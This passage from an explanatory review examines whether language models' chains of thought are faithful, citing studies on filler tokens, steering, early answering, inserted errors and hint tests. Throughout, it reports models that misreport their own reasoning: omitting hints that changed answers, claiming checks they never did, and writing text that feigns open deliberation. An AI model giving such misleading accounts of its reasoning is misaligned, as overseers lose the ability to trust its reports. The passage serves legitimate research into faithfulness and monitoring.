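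Of the eight benchmarks, only AQuA is a strong test of either idea. A chain of thought raised accuracy on AQuA by 15.3 points, from 28% to 43%, but by less than 5 points on six of the others, and it lowered accuracy on the last. When the gain is only a point or two, replacing the chain with dots or rewording it can't show much about where the gain comes from. The rewording test is also limited because Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning of each chain. The model wrote the rest itself and could have hidden information there. They avoided rewording whole chains because these usually state the answer at the end.

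Filler tokens didn't help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5, and *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* found no benefit for GPT-3 either. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* showed that this isn't a limit on transformers in general, because small ones could learn to use filler, though only when trained specifically for the task on written steps that could be carried out in parallel. Filler seems suited to problems with parallel steps because the dots give a model more places to calculate at the same time. They don't let the model write down one result and use it in the next step.

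Since then, some large models have started to benefit from filler without being trained to use it. Ryan Greenblatt found this in late 2025 when he tested Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics. In a separate post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, he covered questions that require a model to recall one fact to find the next. Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer greatly improved the most capable models' scores, and repeating the question several times worked about as well. On questions with three such steps, filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

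Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found the same effect in two models with public weights. The table gives percent accuracy without and then with filler. The kind and amount of filler varied between tasks.

| Example question | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93? | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| What is the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon? | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
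| What is the last letter of the capital of Haryana? | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? (shortened) | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Filler made of dots, numbers in order or the alphabet helped by similar amounts. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help at all. Large models didn't all benefit consistently. Qwen 3 480B improved by 4 points on the letter questions but not at all on addition.

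Brauer and colleagues could also read the intermediate values of the calculation from DeepSeek V3's internal states (the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer) while it processed the dots. For a question about tungsten and carbon, the first atomic number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the two atomic numbers were usually still in its internal states, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

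To test whether the model used these values, the researchers took the internal states at the dots from one question and inserted them into another question with the same number to add but a different fact. With 100 dots, the model then gave the first question's answer in 13% of cases. Even when it didn't, that answer usually became much more likely.

When DeepSeek V3 solved the systems of equations with filler dots, however, the intermediate values formed in the same sequence of layers as when it answered immediately, but over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The written steps therefore seem to change how the calculation proceeds, while filler only gives the model more room for the calculation it would have done anyway.

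Lanham and colleagues' negative result therefore no longer holds for all models, and extra computation may contribute to the gain in recent ones. To estimate how much it contributes, researchers would need to compare direct answering, filler and a written chain on the same questions, with as many filler tokens as chain tokens.

Researchers would also have to choose the filler carefully. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), one model solved 90.6% of a set of multiplication problems without filler. When the filler consisted of words such as animal or fruit names, its accuracy fell to nearly zero, partly because the model stopped answering in the short format shown in the prompt's examples. A filler test can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to computation.

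### Changing one internal state

If a chain of thought works by bringing a model into a suitable internal state, it might be possible to produce that state directly. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tried this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They applied a four-step method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 25 tasks, including GSM8K, StrategyQA and most of BIG-Bench Hard.

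1. The model answers the question with a chain of thought, and the researchers save its internal state at each token of the chain.
2. They ask the same question again with an instruction to give only the answer. Just before the model starts to write, they replace its internal state at one late layer with a saved one, and they repeat this for every saved state.
3. They sort the saved states by whether the model then gave the correct answer. For Llama, 17% of the states led to it on average.
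4. They average the successful states (c⁺) and the unsuccessful ones (c⁻), and calculate the direction c⁺ − 0.5·c⁻. They then ask for a direct answer once more and turn the model's state to point in that direction before it writes anything.

Llama's mean accuracy rose from 46% with the ordinary direct prompt to 85%, compared with 69% with its chains of thought. Qwen's rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% with its chains. Both models wrote an average of 19 tokens per question, about a tenth as many as in their chains.

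These figures depend on knowing the right answer. In step 3, the researchers compare each result with the official answer, so every direction comes from states that led to the correct answer to that same question. A chain has around 200 states, and the method can try each one. On a true-or-false question, many of these attempts would succeed by luck. On the yes-or-no and true-or-false tasks, almost half of Qwen's did. On a multiple-choice question, a successful state may only make the model write the right letter.

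No one could therefore get 85% accuracy on new questions with this method. The 85% also doesn't show that the model could have done without the chain, because the researchers needed the chain to build the direction. When Mehrafarin and Konstas removed the dependence on a question's own answer, the gain disappeared. Using the average direction across all the questions in a task left Llama's mean accuracy at 46% and lowered Qwen's from 52% to 50%. They also trained a program to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, and accuracy stayed the same as with the direct prompt.

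The study shows that one change to a model's state can be enough to start it on a correct solution. With its state turned in the chosen direction, Llama answered true-or-false logic problems in about 3 tokens and got nearly all of them right. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 9% to 86%, about the same as with a chain of thought, but it wrote an average of 39 tokens per problem. It still wrote out the calculations, without most of the prose that surrounds them in an ordinary chain of thought. For example, in a problem where Ali has $21 and Leila gives him half of her $100, it wrote out the addition of 21 and 50 before answering 71.

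## Does a small gain mean that the written reasoning is decoration?

Chains of thought lowered average accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 1.3 points in Sprague and colleagues' tests. Such a small change may seem to show that the written reasoning is decoration, or post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after it has already settled on an answer.

The argument assumes that a small gain means unchanged answers, and that unchanged answers mean unused reasoning. Both assumptions can be false.

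### Small gains with many changed answers

Reasoning can correct some answers and spoil almost as many others, leaving a small gain. In the earlier example, 50 answers changed but the gain was only 4 points. The gain also excludes every answer that changes from one wrong option to another.

If d is a model's accuracy with direct answering and c its accuracy with a chain of thought, the two scores only put limits on how many answers change:

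|c − d| ≤ share of answers that change ≤ (1 − d) + (1 − c).

The lower limit on the share of changed answers holds because each changed answer can move the total by at most one question. The upper limit holds because an answer that is right both times has not changed. A model that scores 96% both directly and with a chain of thought can therefore change at most 8% of its answers. If it scores 42% directly and 43% with a chain of thought, the share could be anything from 1% to 100%. A small gain is therefore good evidence that few answers changed only when the benchmark is easy.

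Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, examined whether chains on commonsense and similar tasks justify a predetermined answer, or influence the answer without improving it. They counted how often eight models changed their answers on nine sets of multiple-choice questions, including CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, GPQA and parts of MuSR. The table compares each model's preferred answer before and after its chain. The gains are simple averages over the models and question sets in each group, calculated from the paper's reported accuracies.

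| Kind of model | Answers changed | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to follow instructions (3 models) | 25% | 0.5 |
| Trained to reason by reinforcement learning (2 models) | 24% | 13.6 |
| Trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 (3 models) | 65% | 29.8 |

The first two groups changed about the same share of their answers, but one gained almost nothing and the other gained nearly 14 points. Random sampling can't explain the changes in the first group, because those models always chose the most probable next token. The 65% in the last row is harder to interpret because those models scored only 19% to 20% on CommonsenseQA when they answered immediately, no better than guessing among five options.

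A small gain suggests that a model has little need for its chain of thought, but its answer may still depend on the chain. Suppose a model can answer 17 × 24 correctly at once, but with a chain of thought it writes 340 and 68 and adds them. It answers 408 both times, so the gain is zero. If someone changes the 68 to 58 and the model then answers 398, it was using the written steps even though it didn't need them.

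### Cutting chains short and adding mistakes

Lanham and colleagues ran one test that mostly measures whether the model needs its written reasoning and another that mostly measures whether the model uses it. They used the same 175-billion-parameter model and eight benchmarks as in their experiment with filler tokens.

The early-answering test cut each chain of thought before the first sentence and after every sentence, and had the model answer from what was left. It then compared each answer with the one the model gave after the complete chain. The results were summarised as an "area over the curve", which is roughly the share of answers that differ from the final one, averaged over all the cutting points. If 40% of answers differ with no chain, and 30%, 20%, 10% and 0% differ after the first, second, third and fourth sentences, the score is 0.20. A score of zero would mean that the model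 gave its final answer at every cutting point.

In the added-mistakes test, another language model introduced an error into one sentence of the chain. The original model then continued the chain from there and answered. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own at least one television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer, the percentage of the whole population with at least four, is 7.2%. When the error changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

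The table gives accuracy in percent, the gain in points and the score on each test. Higher scores mean the answer depended more on the chain.

| Benchmark | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Gain | Early answering | Added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 28 | 43 | 15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | 42 | 43 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 68 | 71 | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 71 | 66 | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
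| TruthfulQA | 59 | 63 | 4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA | 82 | 84 | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge | 88 | 90 | 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy | 96 | 96 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

A small gain alone doesn't show whether the model's answers depend on its written reasoning. Scores on LogiQA and ARC Easy both rose by about 1 point. On ARC Easy, which has grade-school science questions, the model's answer before it wrote any reasoning was almost always the same as its final answer. On LogiQA, its answers depended on the reasoning more than they did on any other benchmark except AQuA.

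Chain-of-thought lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. HellaSwag's early-answering score equals MMLU's and is higher than the scores of four benchmarks where accuracy rose. The drop in accuracy is also evidence that the written reasoning isn't decoration, because text that doesn't influence the answers can't make them worse.

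Both tests have weaknesses. A late change in the early-answering test may only show that the model copied the conclusion at the end of the chain. In the added-mistakes test, the model writes a new continuation that is partly random, so it can end on a different answer even without a mistake. This may partly explain why the added-mistakes scores are higher on every benchmark, by 0.05 to 0.11. They would also be higher if models used steps they didn't need.

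### What eight benchmarks can support

Lanham and colleagues report little correlation between the gain and either score, but the figures in the table are less clear. Across all eight benchmarks, the correlation between the gain and the early-answering score is 0.72, on a scale from −1 to 1. Without AQuA, it is −0.10. For the added-mistakes score, the correlation is 0.69 with AQuA and −0.18 without it.

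AQuA has this much influence because its gain is more than three times the next largest and its dependence on the chain is also the highest. The other seven benchmarks cluster together with no clear trend, and adding one distant point to such a cluster can produce a strong correlation. Using the benchmarks' ranks instead of their actual values reduces AQuA's influence and gives a correlation of about 0.35.

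Eight points are too few to show whether gain and dependence are linked. If they were a random sample of benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from 0.02 to 0.94 with AQuA and from −0.79 to 0.71 without it. The data are therefore compatible with a strong link or almost none. The sample also isn't random, because Lanham and colleagues picked tasks they expected to benefit from reasoning.

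However, the single counterexample of LogiQA is enough to show that a small gain does not guarantee that the model ignores its chain. Estimating how often a model uses its chain despite a small gain would take dozens of benchmarks or, better, results for individual questions.

Accuracy with direct answering predicts dependence on the written reasoning much better than the gain does. Its correlation with the early-answering score is −0.94, and −0.95 without AQuA. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because few answers can change when accuracy is high both with and without the chain. On ARC Easy, at most about 8% of answers can change between direct answering and the full chain, so the score has to be low. LogiQA leaves far more room for changes because the model gets most of its questions wrong.

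Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, raise a related doubt about whether a simpler measure captures faithfulness. They tested three families of open models, counting how often a model gave the same answer with and without a chain. Weak models can score high because they tend to pick the same letter whatever the question, so Bentham and colleagues divided the score by how often a model kept its letter when they shuffled the options. Accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score, compared with 2.5% for the uncorrected one.

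However, the correction itself probably creates some of that correlation. A perfect model gives the same answers with and without a chain. When four options are shuffled, the right answer keeps its letter only about a quarter of the time, so the model's corrected score is 1 / 0.25 = 4. A model that always picks A keeps its letter after every shuffle, so its score is 1 / 1 = 1. Neither model's answers depend on its chain, so the difference between 4 and 1 reflects only accuracy.

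Comparing models of different sizes on the same benchmark gives the inference some support. Lanham and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after a chain more often than a 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight benchmarks. On four of them, the model size that gained most from a chain was also the one at which answers depended most on it. On addition problems, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sums were easier. Models that need a chain less on a given task therefore tend to change fewer answers after writing one.

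### Sufficiency and necessity

The word "decoration" conflates several properties of a chain, which *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) separates. Here P is the prompt, C is the chain and A is the model's answer.

- The chain is sufficient if it determines the answer, so that a reader who sees only the chain can tell what the answer will be. In symbols, H(A|C) is low.
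- It is necessary if the model relies on it, so that changing C changes A.
- It is complete if the prompt tells a reader nothing more about the answer once the chain is known, or I(P;A|C) ≈ 0.

Jia and colleagues hold that a faithful chain needs all three properties. In each definition, A is the model's own answer, whether right or wrong. The definitions don't depend on accuracy, so a difference between two accuracies can't measure any of these properties directly.

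A chain can be sufficient but not necessary, as when a model has memorised that 17 × 24 is 408 but writes out correct partial products anyway. It can also be necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a model is asked whether a pear would float, and its chain gives only the pear's density. The model may need that chain to answer yes, but the chain doesn't determine the answer without the question. A short chain can therefore fail the test for sufficiency just because it doesn't repeat the question, which is a drawback of the definition.

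A chain is decoration if the model does not need it to reach its answer, even if the chain is sufficient to work out that answer. To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give another model only the chain and calculate how uncertain that model is about the answer. In one test of necessity, they block the original model's access to the chain and record how far its answer probabilities shift. In another, they compare how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the internal representations of the chain's tokens and of the prompt's tokens.

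They checked these measures on two models, using GPQA questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its chains and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%, so they expected Qwen to score higher on necessity. Qwen scored higher on the sensitivity measure but lower on the blocking measure.

Jia and colleagues conclude that the blocking measure is unreliable, which matters here because blocking the chain resembles direct answering. But whether a chain acknowledges a hint mainly shows whether it is complete, and they say themselves that a chain can be complete without being necessary. The blocking measure may therefore have been right about necessity.

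### Easy questions and hard ones

A small gain is stronger evidence that the written reasoning is decoration when the questions are easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, partway through their reasoning and tried to predict their final answers in three ways. They made the model answer immediately, trained a small program (a probe) to predict the answer from the model's internal states, and had another language model read the text so far and report whether it indicated an answer.

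On MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with its errors marked, the forced answers and the probe were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, but the reader of the text could not identify the answer until much later. The models had an answer early and kept writing text that read as if the question were still open. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the text reader improved as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means that the answer appeared in the text about as fast as it formed inside the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the models once the probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

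These results fit the small gains on MMLU in earlier sections. But even easy benchmarks contain questions a model is unsure about. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, which suggests that the models' internal answers were changing too.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether models use their chains as questions get harder. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its chain and made the model continue from there. In arithmetic they changed a number or an operation. In other subjects they inserted a false claim, such as a sentence that ruled out the correct option. The table gives, in percent, each model's accuracy on the benchmark and then the share of altered chains that led to a wrong answer.

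| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 / 3.9 | 74.8 / 22.3 | 57.9 / 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 / 12.4 | 40.8 / 62.8 | 40.1 / 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 38.5 / 5.1 | 52.4 / 2.7 | 20.2 / 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama followed the altered step more often on benchmarks that were harder for them. The same held within MMLU, where Gemma followed it in anywhere from 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The kind of alteration can't fully explain this pattern, since changing a number misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on the multi-step arithmetic task in BIG-Bench Hard. Inserted false claims misled it in 6.5% and 18.6% of cases. The DeepSeek model, which was trained on reasoning, rarely followed an error on any benchmark.

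The contrast with BIG-Bench Hard is probably smaller than it looks in the table. Two people checked a random sample of continuations and judged that the error had carried through in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the study's own labels. They found 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the order of the three benchmarks was the same. The models were also small, and keeping only questions they had answered correctly removed many more of the hard questions than of the easy ones.

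Jia and Mu call chains decorative on easy tasks and load-bearing on hard ones. But "decorative" is too strong for GSM8K, where chains of thought produce some of their largest gains. In Jia and Mu's test, the model still has the question and writes the rest of its chain, so it can ignore the false number, redo the calculation and reach the right answer through the new steps. A low share therefore shows that one bad step rarely misleads the model, not that the model could answer correctly without any steps.

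### Decisions to refuse a request

Some of the best evidence that written reasoning is decoration comes from a task with no calculation. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four open reasoning models harmful and harmless requests and recorded whether they refused or complied. They collected 32 responses to each request with thinking and 32 without, and compared the majority decisions. The two decisions matched for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request.

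The decision was also largely predictable before the model wrote out its reasoning. Ri and colleagues trained a probe on the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking. When one response that ended in refusal was compared with one that ended in compliance, the probe scored the refusal higher 84% to 95% of the time. A similar classifier given only the first word did little better than chance.

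In 15% to 34% of the reasoning texts, the model switched at least once between leaning towards refusing and leaning towards complying. To test whether these switches affected the final decision, Ri and colleagues cut the text just before and just after each one and sampled 100 responses from each point. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect. Those that did nearly always moved the decision in the direction the text implied.

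Much of this reasoning looks like decoration, and there may be little to reason about when a request is clearly harmful or clearly harmless. But thinking changed up to 30% of decisions for some models, and an overall accuracy score might not show those changes. Thinking made three of the models more willing to comply with both kinds of request, and it made gpt-oss-20b less willing. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and thinking makes it comply with 15 more of each. It now handles 15 requests worse and 15 better, so its accuracy doesn't change.

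A decision that can be predicted early may still depend on the later text, because the early state could determine what the model writes, and the text could then determine the decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this by changing the early state. They studied decisions about whether to call an external tool, which a probe could sometimes predict before the first token of reasoning. Pushing the internal state towards the opposite decision reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought then often justified the new decision. This shows that the early state has a causal effect, but in many cases the push did not change the outcome.

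### Unused reasoning can still be accurate

Even if the evidence shows that a model settled on its answer before writing its chain, the chain may still be faithful, because the model may have reached the answer internally for the same reasons it later wrote down. Lanham and colleagues make this point. They treat post-hoc reasoning as a warning sign rather than proof, because there are more ways for it to be unfaithful.

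Lewis-Lim and colleagues found a case in which the chain of thought had little influence on the answer but gave a true reason for it. They added a cue to some questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and looked at the cases where the model switched to that option. When QwQ-32B mentioned the cue in its reasoning on GPQA, its confidence in the suggested answer was already high before the chain began and stayed fairly steady.

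Tests of dependence are therefore only indirect evidence about faithfulness, and they agree poorly with human judgments of it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several measures of this general kind, which use only a model's outputs, with human labels for individual chains. When the model's answer was correct, the measures ranked an unfaithful chain as more suspect than a faithful one 63% to 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the answer was wrong, none was detectably better than chance, and this group contained 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful. The labellers couldn't see inside the models either, so some of the disagreement may come from their mistakes.

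## Does a large gain mean that the written reasoning is faithful?

In Hoshino and colleagues' tests, a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K from 46.9% to 84.2%. A gain this large does not by itself prove that the model calculates its answer through the written steps, or that a reader can see from them how it reached that answer.

If the two conditions differ only in the written text, the text must have caused the extra correct answers. If accuracy is d with direct answering and c with a chain, then at least (c − d) / c of the questions the model gets right with a chain are ones it would have missed answering directly. For GPT-4o, that is 37.3 / 84.2, or 44%.

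However, a text can cause a right answer without explaining it. The model may pick out a number without following the argument around it, and some of the steps may not affect the answer. The chain may also leave out something that did. Suppose a model values a house by multiplying its floor area by a price per square metre. It can't do the multiplication without writing it down, so the gain is large and the written arithmetic is a true record of the calculation. But the chain is still incomplete, because it omits the real reason for the price. The model chose that price because the user had mentioned the sum they hoped to get, but wrote that it was based on the local market.

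The inference has some support. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues (2025) as evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. But this is a tendency, and readers also need to know when it fails.

### Right answers with invalid steps

A program can't usually check a chain of thought written in ordinary language. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems. One problem gives facts about the animals in a salt marsh and their organs, in random order, and asks how many organs the marsh contains. Each sentence of the solution calculates one quantity from quantities already defined. The generator records which quantities depend on which, so a program can check that each step uses the right inputs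 and does the arithmetic correctly.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. One model learned from valid solutions and another learned to give only the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by the percentage of the first model's correct answers that came with an invalid solution.

| Operations | Answer only | With written steps | Correct answers with invalid steps |
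|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 24.7 | 98.8 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 18.0 | 83.3 | 7.5 |
| 23 | 17.7 | 58.0 | 31.6 |

On problems with 15 operations, the gain was 74 points and nearly every correct answer had a valid solution. On the longest problems, the gain was still 40 points, but almost a third of the correct answers had steps that did not properly derive them. About half of these invalid solutions had no error in form or arithmetic, so a reader could detect the mistake only by comparing the steps with the problem.

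Some of those right answers were probably luck. All iGSM arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, and multiplying by zero gives zero, so always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. On 2,470 of the longest problems, the model gave a wrong answer or an invalid solution, and it still answered 750 of them (30%) correctly. Answers that happened to be zero could account for perhaps half of those 750.

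An invalid solution can also be faithful. The checker rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity, even if that quantity has the same value as the right one. A model that makes this mistake may calculate its answer exactly as written. Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure faithfulness, and their result shows only that a large gain doesn't guarantee a valid derivation.

The researchers also kept the text of some problems and changed the question. Every training problem had asked for the last quantity in a chain of dependencies, so the model could leave out irrelevant steps by working toward that quantity. On original questions with 20 operations, 0.4% of its correct answers included an unnecessary step. When the researchers asked about a randomly chosen quantity instead, this rose to 3.7%. In larger problems with more irrelevant information, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of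 the unnecessary steps were part of the solution to the original question. The model was partly following a habit from training, but a reader who saw only the original questions might have thought it chose its steps to suit each one.

In a separate experiment, the researchers put the words and symbols in the first 30% of each training solution's sentences into random order and left the rest intact. A model trained on these solutions learned to write a scrambled block followed by readable steps. It never produced a valid solution, yet it scored 74.9% on problems with 15 operations, 50 points above the model that gave only answers. The scrambled block still contained the names and numbers, and the model could evidently use them, much as the models in Wang and Wei's tests could use shuffled words. However, ordinary text is unlikely to teach a model to write this way.

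Another model learned from solutions to unrelated problems. It correctly answered 81.7% of problems with up to 15 operations, even though every solution it wrote was for a different problem. But the answer-only model scored 87.6% on the same range, so the irrelevant solutions produced no gain. A comparison with direct answering can therefore reveal when written reasoning doesn't improve accuracy, but not whether reasoning that does improve it is a good explanation.

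Larger models also reach right answers through bad steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 215 problems with hard-to-guess answers from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem is to find the positive integers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the text contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

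If the model did guess after one failed attempt, most of this text is an accurate record of poor reasoning, and only the claim about a careful examination is misleading. Such shortcuts tended to recur on the same problems. When the researchers generated new attempts at problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% contained one, compared with 18.8% overall. Shortcuts were less common in models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 114 of the problems with thinking on and 69 with it off, and its correct solutions contained fewer shortcuts with thinking on. In this case, the more successful reasoning was also sounder, but the model wrote out steps in both settings, so the difference is not a gain over direct answering.

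### Which steps made a difference

Even in a valid solution, a reader may want to know which steps mattered most. Du and colleagues measured this by having a model continue its own chain of thought many times from the same point. If V(s) is the chance that the model reaches its original answer when it continues from text s, the importance of the next step a is

A(s,a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s).

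In one chain for a geometry problem, the model twice suggested that it might have made a mistake. The two sentences look about equally important, but only the second changed the model's chance of reaching its answer. It led the model to a wrong sign in one point's coordinates and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

The researchers sampled 50 continuations from each point, using Qwen3 models. When the true chance is near 50%, an estimate from 50 samples has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 10 points. To reduce this noise, they pooled neighbouring steps and called a step consequential only if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the chance by more than 10 points. When Qwen3-1.7B worked on mathematics problems with thinking off, only 1.8% of the steps in its chains met this standard.

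Other language models were poor at finding those steps from the text, and training them for the task helped mainly in chains that ended in a wrong answer. In those chains, 55–60% of the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest were consequential, compared with only 8–16% in chains that ended in a right answer. Ranking the steps by half of the sampled continuations, instead of by their text, achieved 72% on the chains with right answers, so measurement noise can't explain most of the shortfall. The wrong chains may have been easier because the consequential step often stated the answer. The researchers did not test human readers.

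A necessary step can have a low score, because the model can still write whatever is missing, as it could after an altered step in Jia and Mu's test. Suppose it gets a multiplication right 25% of the time directly and 98% of the time with written partial products. Its chance of success can stay near 98% throughout the chain, so that no step is consequential even though the gain is 73 points. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a logically necessary step can have a score of zero. Their score measures how much a step changes the chance of success, given everything the model would probably have written next.

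With thinking on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. The paper describes such problems as "effectively solved before the response begins". But a high chance of success at the first step means only that the model is likely to succeed if it writes the rest of its reasoning, not that it could have answered at once.

### Influences the chain leaves out

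A chain can consist entirely of valid, useful steps and still omit the reason for an answer. Researchers usually test for this by giving a model a hint and checking whether it mentions the hint when it switches to the suggested answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used this test. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing the method in 2023. They found that cues such as an answer attributed to an expert changed models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention the cues.

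Models trained to reason at length also often fail to mention hints that changed their answers. Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young ran a similar test on 12 newer or comparable open models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a written hint changed the answer, the chain acknowledged it 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size. It also varied widely with the kind of hint. The chains acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those attributed to a Stanford professor, and 35.5% of those claiming that the model had given the same answer before.

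These rates depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and judge the chains. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in this study, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement partly explain the increase. A second method of classifying the same chains gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

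Some answers may also have switched by accident, leaving the model nothing to disclose. Another cue contained no text and only moved the target answer to the first position. Answers switched to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs with this cue, which is a rough guide to how often a switch might happen by accident. If 186 of the 650 switches after the previous-answer hint were accidental, and none of those chains mentioned the hint, the share of the remaining chains that mentioned it would be about 50% instead of 35.5%, and the other half would still have left out the reason for the switch.

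People who see only the final response learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses did. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they recognised while reasoning. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that final responses are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

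A large gain on ordinary questions does little to rule out this problem, because a model can stop needing its chain when the prompt suggests an answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 questions about who was in the wrong in everyday conflicts. The share of its chains with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without a hint to 15% with one. In one example with a hint, the model was almost certain to give the suggested answer from the start.

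### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Influences that the written reasoning leaves out also affect answers to questions without hints. Arcuschin and colleagues wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that compare the same two things in opposite orders, so one answer must be yes and the other no. They asked each question ten times and told the model to think step by step.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then the reverse. In a longer test of this pair, it answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, usually on the grounds that the river is in the northern hemisphere. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river. But when asked whether it is, the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, and many of these responses argued that "south of" means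 little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but a model simply applying one rule would not give both.

The researchers called a pair of questions unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 points, the model had to favour either yes or no on that type of question, and it had to be less accurate on the question whose correct answer was the one it didn't favour. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful pairs for each model.

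| Developer | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini 13.49; ChatGPT-4o 0.49; GPT-4o (August 2024) 0.37 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku 7.42; Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.84; Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.45; Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking 0.04 (short limit) and 0.25 (long limit) |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 6.54; Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.17; Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 32B 4.50 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B, base version 3.25; Llama 3.3 70B 2.09 |
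| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 1.23; DeepSeek-R1 0.37 |

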